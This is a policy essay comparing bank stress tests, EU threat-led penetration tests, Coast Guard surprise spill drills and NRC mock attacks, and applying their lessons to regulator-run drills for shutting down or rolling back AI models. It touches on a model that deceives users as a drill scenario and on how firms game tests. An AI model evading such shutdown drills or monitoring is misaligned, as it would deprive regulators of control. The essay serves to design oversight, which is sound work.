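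None of this proves that banks gamed the test, because a bank whose business changes slowly should get similar results from a consistent test. Glasserman and Tangirala worry that a routine test could lead banks to arrange their business around one known hurdle and create new risks that are harder to detect. Gallardo and colleagues, whose study Niepmann and Stebunovs summarise, found signs that banks had started to use their knowledge of the test. As results became more stable, the more sophisticated banks managed their capital above the legal minimum more aggressively. The Fed might not consider that a fault, since it now wants banks to be able to plan ahead.

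Banks complain of the opposite problem, that their results are volatile. An economist at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued in testimony to Congress that this volatility leads banks to hold extra capital as "uncertainty buffers", which makes credit more expensive (Covas, 2024).

Both sides could be right, because a correlation shows whether the same banks do badly each year, but not how badly. It would be perfect even if every bank's losses halved from one year to the next. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the tested banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test, compared with 1.6 points in the 2026 test. A bank might have predicted its rank quite well but misjudged how much capital it would need.

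The two 2014 scenarios illustrate a risk for AI drills. A regulator could change the story every year, from a cyberattack to a leaked pathogen design to a model that deceives its users, along with the model's name, the victim and the hour. But if the right response were always to run the same command on the same service, the drills would still test only one ability.

### Banks that became safer, and who paid for it

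The clearest signs of gaming come from rules under which banks estimate their own risks. Several studies find that banks actually reduced risk where the Fed makes the estimates. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found that tested US banks cut their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. The cuts improve a bank's test result, but they also reduce the losses it would suffer in a recession, so they don't count as optimising to the test. The same is true of the cuts that Bräuning and Fillat found, which they call a desirable outcome.

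In *Bank Stress Testing*, Schneider, Strahan and Yang looked for signs that powerful banks had won easier tests. They found instead that the large trading banks, whose failure would do the most damage, faced tougher tests than other banks and responded with more conservative plans for paying out capital.

Another study compared banks on either side of the size thresholds at which US testing rules apply. Banks near a threshold should otherwise be fairly similar, so this is a better comparison than one between very large and small banks. According to *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns*, published by Brattle, the consultancy where one of the study's authors works, the study found that stress tests made banks less inclined to shift into riskier assets, but that their lending became more concentrated as they left those assets. A bank that lends to fewer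 kinds of borrower has more to lose if one kind gets into trouble, so the gain in safety is probably smaller than the first result suggests.

Europe's test may also have made banks safer, even though its banks run their own models. In the presentation where he questioned the gaming result, Kok also reported early findings from work with two colleagues. After the 2016 test, new defaults fell at the tested banks relative to banks outside it. The tested banks' estimates of future default fell too, but banks can shade those estimates much more easily than the number of borrowers who have stopped paying. The comparison has the usual drawback that the tested banks are bigger. Kok's explanation was that banks learn when supervisors challenge their models. He and three co-authors published the full study in 2023 under a title that refers to the test's "disciplining effect".

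Kok's findings are consistent with those of Niepmann and Stebunovs. A bank can make its projections too optimistic and lend more carefully in the same year, and the staff who do the two jobs may have little contact. A regulator that finds gaming therefore can't conclude that its test is useless. Even if banks have really improved, though, it can't use the test results to measure by how much.

Some of the harm fell on borrowers. Bräuning and Fillat found that investment growth fell substantially at firms whose banks fared worse in the tests. They ended their data in 2016, before new international capital rules took full effect, to make the effect of the tests easier to isolate. Some of the lost loans may have been ones a prudent bank should never have made, but firms with sound projects would also have suffered if their banks had fared badly.

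A demanding drill could have a similar drawback in AI. Suppose a developer finds that one reseller always takes three hours to stop the developer's model, so it ends the contract. The developer's stop time falls for a good reason, because fewer copies of the model are beyond its immediate control. But the reseller's customers have to find another model, and some may choose one from a developer too small for the regulator to test.

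## Tests that make financial firms recover their systems

In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, made 28 of them restore computer systems from backups and show that the restoration had worked. Capital stress tests don't require this, but a bank with plenty of capital still can't make payments if its systems are down. So European supervisors now also test whether financial firms can keep their services running or restore them. In some of these tests, hired specialists attack a bank's live systems, and the bank's own security staff don't know it is a test.

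### The ECB's recovery test

The ECB's scenario began after a cyberattack had got past every safeguard and badly damaged the databases of the bank's core systems. Tuominen (2024), an ECB supervisor, explained in *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats* that preventing all attacks is extremely difficult, so the ECB tested what banks would do after one succeeded. An AI regulator could also start its exercise after the safeguards have failed, so that a developer couldn't use the exercise to argue that they would have held.

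The ECB (2024) tested 109 banks, nearly all of those it supervised directly. Each had to show that it could start its crisis plans, contact customers, service providers and the police, work out which services an attack would affect, and find workarounds while engineers repaired the systems. It also had to show that it could restore backed-up data and restart the affected services.

Most banks did this on paper. Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining digital risk*, describe two levels of assessment:

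| | 81 banks | 28 banks |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire of 395 items, with documents | Yes | Yes |
| Actual recovery of IT systems from backups | No | Yes, with evidence that it had succeeded |
| Checks by supervisors | Analysis of the bank's answers and documents | The same, plus visits to the bank |

The ECB included every bank based in its area that regulators consider important to the global financial system, then added others to cover different countries and types of business, so the 28 banks were not a random sample. For the remaining 81, it could examine only the capabilities the banks said they had.

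Even the 28 banks had plenty of warning. The ECB announced the test in March 2023 and showed banks a draft method and an outline of the scenario that July. In November it told each bank its group. It released the full scenario on January 3, 2024, and supervisors visited in March and April. The recovery tests therefore showed what a bank could do with months to prepare. That is useful to know, but a bank would probably do worse without warning.

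The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It wanted banks to plan for a wider range of attacks, understand how much they depended on outside technology companies, estimate their losses properly and be able to meet their own recovery targets. Its announcement gives no recovery times and no count of banks that failed to recover. KPMG, a consultancy that advises banks on such tests, wrote in *Latest developments in cyber security* that at some banks, the recovery times the business side required seemed to differ from those achievable in practice.

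Supervisors gave each bank private feedback and used the test results in their annual review of its risks. The ECB had promised that the test would not affect its "Pillar 2 guidance", which recommends how much extra capital each bank should hold. But Abidi and colleagues note that serious weaknesses could still result in a higher binding capital requirement through the annual review, so banks had reason to take the test seriously. In that year's review, technology risk had the worst average score of anything the ECB assessed, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2024 SREP* (2024). A separate check of basic security at a smaller group of banks found weak backups and recovery at some of them, which broadly matched the stress test's findings.

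### More spending, but slower recovery

Abidi and colleagues, three of whom work at the ECB, studied whether the test changed what banks did. They used confidential records from 96 of the banks and left out 2022, because some banks reported that year's figures after they had heard about the test. Average spending on IT security was about 45 percent higher in 2023 and 2024 than in 2019 to 2021, after allowing for changes in the banks' size and finances. Banks that had been spending less than expected for their size and risks raised their spending by about 81 percent relative to the other banks.

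The study attributes this to scrutiny, since the test carried no automatic capital penalty and the ECB did not publish individual banks' results. The increase was concentrated among lagging banks in which supervisors had found more serious weaknesses or whose data they had questioned more. This is encouraging for a regulator that can't or won't impose fines. But banks were also preparing for a new EU law on digital resilience, which may explain part of the overall increase. Part of the lagging banks' catch-up may also be a return to normal after unusually low spending in 2020 and 2021. And banks with worse weaknesses would have had more to fix even if supervisors had asked fewer questions.

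It is less clear that banks got better at recovering. Average losses from successful attacks fell by more than half and banks detected incidents slightly faster, but they took 48 percent longer to recover. Abidi and colleagues connect this to more sophisticated attacks. Recovery times also vary enormously between banks, so a few very long outages could have raised the average. The figures don't establish that the test slowed recovery, but they are a good reason for regulators to measure recovery directly. An AI developer could similarly double its budget for shutdown tools without being able to stop its model any faster.

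### Attacks that the defenders do not expect

In its test, the ECB told banks what had happened to them. In a real attack, staff have to notice it first, which is the step that went wrong at OpenAI in June 2026. Financial supervisors check whether staff notice attacks through threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a firm's systems as its most likely attackers would, and the people defending those systems aren't told.

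In Britain, these tests are part of a programme called CBEST, which uses the live corporate systems of important financial institutions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024). US regulators have focused more on tabletop exercises, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. EU authorities developed a common framework called TIBER-EU. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected firms to undergo such tests, at least every three years according to slides by McCaul (2024), then a senior supervisor at the ECB.

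*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and closely follows TIBER-EU. A public authority, often the firm's own supervisor, oversees the test from start to finish.

| Phase | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The authority notifies the firm. The firm appoints someone to run the test and proposes which critical services to include | 3 months for the first plan, 6 months for the full scope |
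| Threat intelligence | An outside company studies who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios. The firm picks at least three | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Active test | Testers try to reach agreed targets in the live systems and report progress every week | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | The firm tells its defenders about the test. Testers and defenders write reports and replay the attack together | 4 weeks for the testers' report, 10 weeks for the defenders' report and the replay |
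| Repair | The firm submits a summary of the findings and a repair plan | 8 weeks after the authority accepts the reports |

A firm that used all the time allowed would take more than a year to complete the test. The authority has to approve the scope, the threat report and the test plan before the attack begins, so a firm can't quietly choose an easy test.

At most one scenario may involve an imagined future threat, and the rest must be based on evidence about real attackers. An AI regulator could apply this rule only loosely, because few models have escaped their developer's control.

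### The control team

Inside the firm, only its management body and a small control team know about the test. The control team manages the test and can halt it. Its leader needs enough seniority to make decisions quickly, and its members need access to the firm's top managers. Everyone involved uses a code name for the test where possible. According to the regulation, secrecy matters because security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, making the result better than it should be.

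If an analyst notices a strange login during a test and reports a break-in, the control team has to hear about it quickly, because the bank might otherwise call the police or disconnect its payment system. The team then proposes a way to continue while keeping the test secret, and the authority's test managers have to approve it. An AI developer would need a similar arrangement for planted alerts.

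The obvious objection to these tests is that they could cause the damage they are meant to prevent. The Commission accepts that testers may crash critical systems or lose, alter or disclose data. It relies on several precautions:

- The control team assesses the risks beforehand, and the authority can require it to do more.
- Testers must have insurance, experience and references from earlier tests.
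- They may not touch systems outside the agreed scope or deliberately interrupt a critical service.
- The leader of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens serious disruption. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, testers and defenders can finish the test together in the open.
- Testers must remove their tools afterwards and securely delete any passwords they obtained.

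These precautions seem sensible, but the regulation gives no figures on how often tests have caused damage. They would also need to change for AI, because a live shutdown drill interrupts the model's service on purpose, while a bank's testers can learn a lot without interrupting a critical service. The control team would have to limit the interruption in advance, for example to a close copy of the service or a small share of its users.

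### Why firms get a repair plan instead of a grade

The regulation describes the test as a learning experience, and a grade would not mean much because firms face different scenarios on different systems. Testers who get stuck may also receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the later stages of the attack in the time available. Leg-ups are a good way to find weaknesses deep inside a firm, but they make comparisons between firms unfair, since one firm's testers might have reached their target alone while another's did so only with the control team's help.

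For each weakness, the firm must explain the root cause, propose a repair, name who is responsible, give an expected completion date and describe the risk of leaving the weakness unrepaired. The authority then issues an attestation confirming that the test met the legal requirements, which does not mean that the firm's defences held.

The Commission also strongly encourages authorities not to let officials supervise a firm while they are managing its test. This should make staff more willing to discuss mistakes. The separation is only partial, because the firm's supervisors later receive the repair plan and work with the test managers to interpret it.

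A repair plan works only if the firm carries it out and other firms learn from it. Britain's record is mixed. Regulators again stressed basic precautions that prevent many common incidents in their foreword to the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023). Two years later, according to American Banker, they wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses". The two reports may cover different firms, so they don't prove that any firm ignored its repair plan. But the yearly summaries have not been enough to fix basic weaknesses across the industry.

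### Setting the pass mark before the scenario

A fair pass mark is easier to set for recovery than for defence. British supervisors use an impact tolerance, the longest disruption a firm may allow to an important service. The tolerance depends on how long customers and markets can cope without the service, so it can stay the same whatever caused the outage.

For example, a bank might conclude that its customers would suffer serious harm if they couldn't make payments for more than 12 hours. A supervisor could then test the bank against a cyberattack, a flood or the collapse of a software supplier, and each time check whether payments were working again within 12 hours. The bank would know the standard well in advance but not the event. This avoids much of the conflict over secrecy in the Fed's stress test.

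A firm that sets its own limit on recovery time has a reason to make it lenient, and the ECB's expectation that banks meet their own recovery targets has the same weakness. When an outage could harm the whole financial system, the choice of limit shouldn't be left to one firm. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee therefore set its own expectation for how quickly firms should be able to make critical payments after an incident, as the Bank's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* explains.

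The financial sector's limit on how long a service may be down also fits a rollback, since hospitals or companies that depend on the model can cope without it only for a limited time. For a shutdown, a regulator would instead need to decide how long a dangerous model may keep running after an order.

### The Bank of England's stress tests

The Bank of England has also run voluntary stress tests of long outages, which don't involve live systems. In 2022 it asked providers and users of a retail payment system to work out what would happen if payment data became unreliable. One finding was that firms should plan to reduce harm to customers, for instance by giving them credit, as well as look for another way to deliver the payment. The committee revised its impact tolerance because of this test, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. A time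 limit alone can be a poor guide when data may be wrong, since a bank that restores its systems quickly could send thousands of incorrect payments.

The 2024 test dealt with settlement, the step in which buyers and sellers exchange money and securities. Firms modelled a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one, then discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank published the findings in July 2025. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that the firms had mature plans and models but didn't fully understand the committee's impact tolerance or how their own decisions could make a crisis worse. The committee had set out the original version of that tolerance in March 2021. An AI regulator that published a stop time couldn't assume that developers would understand it.

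Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) also reports that a firm may have no substitute for a large, specialised payment service. Firms that use such a service need to work out beforehand what they would do without it. The same would apply to a company that has built its products around one AI model.

In April 2026 the Bank launched a test in which a cloud company and other outside suppliers suffer a disruption. The test could be especially useful to an AI regulator, because cloud companies also run AI developers' models. The Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. It has also begun inviting companies that it doesn't regulate to join its tests as observers and advisers.

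### Cost, paid testers and secret results

KPMG estimates that a typical bank spent hundreds of hours answering the ECB's questionnaire and collecting evidence. A simulated attack that lasts at least 12 weeks, with months of work before and after, presumably takes far more time. Supervisors have responded by limiting the most demanding tests to firms where an outage would do the most damage. The ECB required only about a quarter of its banks to perform a real recovery. Under DORA, an authority can exempt a large firm whose risks don't justify a test, and firms that share systems can take one test together. The European Banking Federation's *Stress test reaffirms the need for close cooperation between banks and supervisors* (2024) praised the ECB's exercise for producing valuable lessons.

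Another objection is that the tested firm chooses and pays the testers, who may want to be hired again. The EU rules allow a firm to use its own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but at least every third test must use only outside testers. The threat intelligence must always come from an outside company. Before hiring outside testers, the firm must show the authority that they are qualified, and the authority can block the contract.

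These rules ensure that testers are skilled more reliably than they ensure that testers are independent. Not grading the firms probably does more to prevent biased reports, because a firm has less to gain from a flattering report if the only result is a list of repairs. If an AI regulator planned to fine developers for slow shutdowns, it would have a stronger reason to choose and pay the observers itself.

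The last objection is that outsiders rarely learn how a particular firm did, because supervisors publish general lessons but not individual results. *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, by Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, defends this on the grounds that attackers look for weak banks. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness, but the secrecy also makes it hard to check whether supervisors are doing their job. Even in their study of the ECB's test, Abidi and colleagues could publish recovery times only relative to an earlier average, not in days. Supervisors could at least publish the date of each firm's last test and confirm when the firm had finished its repairs, which would help attackers very little.

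## Unannounced drills for oil spills and nuclear plants

In Europe's simulated attacks on banks, a small control team always knows about the test. The US Coast Guard, by contrast, tells nobody at a company before testing whether the company could respond to an oil spill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants, tells the plant weeks ahead when the exercise will happen but tries to keep the guards from learning what the attackers will do.

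### The Coast Guard's surprise drills

Oil terminals and many ships in US waters must have a plan for responding to a spill. Under the rule for ships, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a drill is unannounced if participants don't know its exact date, time and scenario in advance. A shipowner must take part if directed to by the Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer in charge of the area. Companies can choose to meet their other exercise duties by following the *PREP Guidelines* from BSEE, the federal regulator of offshore oil and gas.

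The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026) sets a drill quota for each of 41 port units. Most must run four drills a year, the legal maximum for an area, and the quotas total about 140 nationwide. Units with more than 12 facilities choose candidates by risk, while the others take them in turn. Houston-Galveston has the same quota as northern New England, so a terminal in a busy port could wait many years for a drill. A company that has taken part normally won't face another drill for at least three years.

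The scenario is always an "average most probable discharge", a small spill of at most 50 barrels (about 8,000 litres), such as a leak from a hose while a ship unloads. Officials check whether staff notify the right people and deploy the right equipment. At most terminals, boom (a floating barrier) should be in place within one hour. Skimmers, which lift oil off the water, and tanks to hold the oil should follow within two. A company gets no credit for bringing the equipment to the site without deploying it.

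The Coast Guard reminds its units that the time limits are planning criteria rather than performance standards, so officers may allow extra time for the conditions on the day. That is sensible in a storm, but officers at two ports could judge the same 80-minute deployment differently.

The company normally gets a letter with its result within 10 business days. If it fails, the Coast Guard can drill it again in the same fiscal year, but the repeat doesn't count towards the unit's quota. This stops a unit from filling its quota by repeatedly drilling one failing terminal, but it also gives a busy unit a mild reason to pass a borderline case. The company bears much of the cost because it has to deploy its own or a contractor's equipment, though a successful deployment counts towards exercises it would have to hold anyway.

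A U.S. Coast Guard officer compared these exercises to "pop quizzes" after a facility in Guam passed one in May 2024. It is hard to say how often companies fail them. The Coast Guard reports its drills to the Department of Homeland Security as a performance measure, but its annual order doesn't include a pass rate, and the number of drills measures only inspectors' activity. More openness seems possible, since BSEE has published a summary report on the no-notice drills it ran offshore in 2018 and 2019.

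The drills don't test whether a contractor shared by several companies can handle simultaneous spills. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018* (2017) forbade units to run several drills at once in order to strain a spill contractor, because the Coast Guard had no authority to test contractors this way. Five terminals could therefore pass on five different days with the same boats and crew, but if a hurricane damaged all five on one night, most would have to wait for help.

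### How a mock attack on a nuclear plant works

A 2005 law requires the NRC to evaluate a nuclear plant's security at least once every three years, and the evaluation must include a "force-on-force" exercise. Mock attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to cause a serious accident, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides use blanks and laser equipment that registers hits. The mock attack fits the "design basis threat", the NRC's largely secret description of the attack a plant must be able to withstand.

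Inspectors spend one week at the plant studying its defences, running tabletop drills and writing scenarios, according to a background paper by the NRC staff. The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed plan. The inspectors then give the approved plan to the plant, whose staff prepare the referees and may object to anything they consider unrealistic. The exercise follows two weeks later, or three weeks later from 2027. Some plant employees therefore know the scenario in advance and must keep it from the guards for the exercise to surprise them.

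The NRC gives notice mainly because the plant needs two sets of guards, one to take part in the exercise and one to keep protecting the site, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains. Without the second set, the plant would be vulnerable to a real attack during the exercise. But the plant has to find the extra guards without overworking its staff. This was one reason the NRC held no exercises between September 2001 and February 2003, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The exercises stopped while the danger seemed greatest because guards were already on the highest alert.

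The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results of 33 exercises in 2025, nearly all at power plants:

| Result | Meaning | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their strategy and protected the targets | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers reached some of the equipment they needed, but not all | 1 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong, such as a referee's mistake, and nobody could judge the outcome | 0 |
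| Ineffective | The plant's defences failed | 2 |

Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, never more than two in a year. The NRC gave each failure its mildest grade, "Green". It publishes the national totals but keeps the details of each inspection in a non-public part of the report. It also withholds the schedule from the public.

Despite this low failure rate, exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans or other programmatic documents", according to the NRC staff's background paper, which also says that plants have improved. Inspectors were finding these weaknesses at plants that had already been through several rounds of exercises.

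### What plants did with a year's notice

Before 2001, the NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice of security evaluations, each of which included one or more mock attacks. For *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), GAO, which audits for Congress, read the reports of 80 evaluations. In at least 45 of them, the plant had used the notice to give its guards extra training or to add guards, barriers or defensive positions.

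| Defences on the day | Evaluations | Attackers won at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened for the exercise | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| Only those in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

The comparison is imperfect because the reports mention extra guards in only 11 evaluations, while an NRC official told GAO that plants had used them in 52 of the first 55, with an average of 80 percent more guards than planned. Many of the 35 plants that seemed to rely on their normal defences had therefore probably strengthened them too. If so, they might have done even worse with only their normal defences.

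A plant could send the extra guards home after the exercise, and the NRC could not object because it could hold a plant only to its security plan. The Energy Department, which runs similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, also gave sites up to a year's notice and let them prepare. It solved this problem by making them write every improvement into their security plans and sending inspectors back to check that they had kept the improvements.

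In November 2000 the NRC barred plants from adding guards or barriers for the exercise. By 2006 it had cut the notice it gave them to 8 to 12 weeks, but when GAO watched three inspections, it found that guards could still anticipate parts of the attack. The mock attacks followed the same timetable and usually began soon after the agreed window opened. At one plant, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have shown the guards that evening's targets. At another, guards could see the attackers getting into position.

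GAO also noticed that an exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack. A plant with strong outer defences might never have to show that its inner ones worked. The industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, thought letting the attackers continue would make the exercises more useful.

One of the plants that GAO visited is the best evidence that an exercise can improve a plant's security as well as its test result. The NRC couldn't tell whether the guards there had stopped the attackers, partly because of trouble with the laser equipment and poorly trained referees, some of them volunteers with no background in security. The NRC also had doubts about the plant's defences and ordered a second inspection. The plant's owner said it spent $37 million on security in the next six months, including on new cameras and protected positions for guards, most of which, unlike borrowed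 guards, would still be there a year later. The plant then passed.

A regulator can also make a test too easy because it fears the results. The official who ran the NRC's exercises before 2001 told GAO that the NRC had left out some of the attackers' expected abilities because including them would have made plants fail so often that the programme might have ended. He had reason to worry. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recounts that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed, and that the NRC cancelled the programme that summer under industry pressure and restored it only after staff who objected went to the press. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security, but his account fits what the official told GAO.

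### Who plays the attackers

Before 2001, plants often used their own guards, or guards from other plants, as the attackers. Few of them had trained to attack anything, and some had an interest in losing. The NRC asked the industry to form a properly trained team, and NEI chose Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. "It's like a take-home exam," Congressman Ed Markey said in Time's *Are These Towers Safe?*

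The NRC required Wackenhut to separate its mock attackers from its guards. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC’s Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps and that inspectors could probably spot a rigged exercise, but nobody could guarantee that the two sides never shared information. Wackenhut's promises were voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them. The NRC had also been careless, giving contractors a three-year exercise schedule they did not need.

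An earlier leak at the Energy Department's Y-12 weapons site in Tennessee shows the risk. In June 2003 the guards there won all four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two. The site's manager became suspicious and called in the department's inspector general. Two guards had seen the simulations shortly before the test, according to the inspector general's memo quoted in POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*. Without the predictions, the manager might have taken the four wins as good news.

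The nuclear industry still manages the teams that play the attackers in these drills. By 2026 there were two, one run by the Nuclear Energy Institute and the other by the power companies Entergy and NextEra. Advisers from the military's Special Operations Command watched over them.

### The NRC steps back

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to hand much of this work to the plants. Until the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will keep conducting exercises, but a plant may write its own scenario around targets the NRC picks, subject to the NRC's approval. After that, under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), each plant will run its own exercise and the NRC will only observe. The NRC will also stop labelling results effective or ineffective, and a failed exercise will no longer in itself count as a finding against the plant.

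NRC staff estimated in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the change would cut inspectors' time from 393 hours to 144 for each plant that wrote its own scenarios. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the saving across all security inspections at about half.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, also expects better exercises. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), he argued that plant operators know their own buildings best and can make scenarios more realistic. He thinks dropping the labels will end a win-or-lose mentality and help both sides learn. European bank supervisors avoid grades for a similar reason, but they still approve the test beforehand and require a repair plan.

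To guard against conflicts of interest, the NRC has relied on independent attackers, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that it writes itself. Its staff concede in a background paper that none of these safeguards applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. Yet the 2005 law requires the NRC to mitigate such conflicts. Lyman calls the decision legally dubious and points out that the staff had not offered it as an option. The NRC could reply that observing an exercise is one way to conduct an evaluation, but it would still need new safeguards. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028.

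They also told staff to tighten oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly, but a decline will be harder to notice without the labels. Staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because nobody would formally judge the outcomes, so the public may lose the yearly count of failures. The NRC could have kept a simple record of what happened in each exercise without treating a loss as a violation.

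### What surprise and notice each buy

| | Coast Guard drill | NRC-led exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What the company knows | The task and the time limits | The date, while the guards shouldn't know the scenario |
| How often | Up to four a year in each area | Every plant at least once every three years |
| What a good result shows | Ordinary staff can do a basic job on an ordinary day | Prepared staff can handle an unfamiliar problem |
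| What it can miss | A large spill, or several at once | How the guards would do without warning |

Companies know the Coast Guard's task in advance, but this matters little, because a crew that has practised until it can lay boom in 50 minutes has the ability the drill is meant to check. But the drill has to stay small, because a company that gets no warning can't arrange cover for its normal work. A small drill provides little evidence of how a company would handle a spill of 50,000 barrels, in which managers would have to choose which stretches of coast to protect.

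Giving notice lets the NRC run an exercise large enough to test whether guards can work out what is happening and change their plans, but the agency learns less about a plant's normal state. Frequent tests can make up for some of this. When GAO compared the NRC with the Energy Department in 2003, the department's rules called for an exercise at every site once a year. Department officials said this made sites keep up their standards, since the next exercise was never more than a few months away.

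### What carries over to software

The Coast Guard's time limits reflect how long it takes to move boats and equipment. Shutting down a model involves no transport, so the one-hour limit for boom doesn't show how long an AI developer should need. The rule against merely staging equipment does apply well to AI, because an engineer who has opened the right console and typed the command without running it has not yet stopped anything. Putting boom in clean water does little harm, but a live shutdown cuts off customers, so a developer may have to practise on a close copy of its service, which no nuclear plant can do.

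A developer would also need a separate team on standby during a drill, because a real incident could begin while its responders were busy with the simulated one. Arranging this should take less advance notice than at a nuclear plant, since engineers don't all have to be on site and a large developer may already have a second team on call. The standby team would need its own access to the monitoring and shutdown tools, and its specialists couldn't also be taking part in the drill.

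Weather cancelled two of the NRC's exercises in 2025 but would rarely affect a drill at an AI developer. Leaks would still matter, because staff might notice a new test account, unusual traffic or a meeting in a manager's calendar, rather than attackers taking up their positions. To check for leaks, a regulator could copy Y-12's manager by asking the developer's engineers beforehand to predict how long the shutdown would take, then looking closely at any result that was much faster.

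The exercises' other limits would apply to software almost unchanged. A drill that ended once the gateway closed would not test the later steps of a shutdown. If a developer doubled its weekend staff for a drill, a rule like the Energy Department's would require it to keep the extra staff. And if several developers depended on the same few engineers at one cloud company to stop their models, each might pass a separate drill without anyone testing whether those engineers could handle several shutdowns at once.

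## What a regulator of AI should announce, withhold and measure

The financial, oil and nuclear tests described so far differ in how much the firm knows beforehand. The table lists six of them, roughly from the most notice to the least.

| Test | Notice | What is secret | Who acts | What the regulator measures | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Every quarter | Nothing | Nobody, because it is a calculation | Capital needed to survive ten bad years | More capital |
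| Fed stress test, after the 2026 reform | Draft scenario by October 15 | The scenario until the balance-sheet date has passed, and the date of the market shock | Nobody, because it is a calculation | Fall in the capital ratio | A larger capital buffer |
| ECB recovery test of 2024 | About ten months | The full scenario, until the test begins | Crisis teams and, at 28 banks, IT staff | Plans, and recovery from backups | Private feedback, and possibly more capital later |
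| NRC mock attack | Several weeks | The scenario, from the guards | The plant's guards | Whether attackers reach vital equipment | An official finding, sometimes a second inspection |
| EU simulated attack on a bank | Months for the control team, none for the defenders | The whole test, from the defenders | Security staff | How far attackers get, and whether staff notice | A repair plan |
| Coast Guard spill drill | None | The date and the scenario | The crew on duty | Correct calls, and equipment in place on time | A letter, and perhaps another drill |

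In the two calculations, a bad result leads directly to a capital requirement, and the dispute over the Fed's secrecy was mainly about the equations that set that requirement. A regulator that times a real shutdown has no such equations to hide. In the four tests where staff have to act, failure usually leads to repairs. Regulators running these tests hide some or all of the event from the responders, but the responders mostly know what their job is.

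### What to publish and what to withhold

An AI regulator could follow the same pattern. Well before any drill, it would publish:

- the abilities it tests, such as noticing that a model is misbehaving, deciding what to do, stopping the model, restoring an earlier version and telling the people affected
- the measure for each ability
- the pass marks, and what happens to a developer that misses them.

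Until the drill begins, it would withhold from the responders:

- the date and hour
- the model
- the trigger, which might be an internal alert, a complaint from a victim or an official order
- the complications, such as a cloud reseller's engineer who doesn't answer the phone.

Publishing a pass mark does no harm if a developer can meet it only by acquiring the ability being tested. For example, if every copy of a model, including those at resellers, has to stop within 30 minutes at any hour, a developer that spends a year preparing for the test will end up able to do it. Publishing is risky when the pass mark measures something narrower than the ability, because a developer could then meet it by adjusting what the regulator sees, as some banks did with theirs.

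A developer that knew the withheld items could prepare in ways that wouldn't last beyond the drill or carry over to other models. If it knew the date, it could put extra staff on that shift. If it knew the model, its engineers could track down every copy the week before, and the regulator would not learn whether they could do the same for any other model. If responders knew the trigger, they would be watching for it, and the drill would no longer be a valid test of detection. The control team has to know all four items so that it can halt the drill safely. Everyone else needs only a rough idea of the workload, such as two full drills in the next 12 months.

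The US government has chosen more secrecy for tests of models' hacking skills. A June order requires several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for these skills, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Secrecy makes sense there because published hacking tasks could end up in a model's training data or give attackers ideas. Publishing a limit on how long a developer may take to stop a model carries neither risk.

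### The case for telling developers more

Developers have recent reasons to distrust standards they can't see. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal regulation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration regularly blocks new models on "unspecified criteria". According to Claims Journal (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's interventions in their releases that summer excessive.

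Under the split proposed here, a developer would know every standard long before the regulator measured it against them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that a US agency revising binding requirements normally has to give notice, take comments and explain its reasons. A developer that thinks a 30-minute standard is impossible to meet could therefore say so before the first drill.

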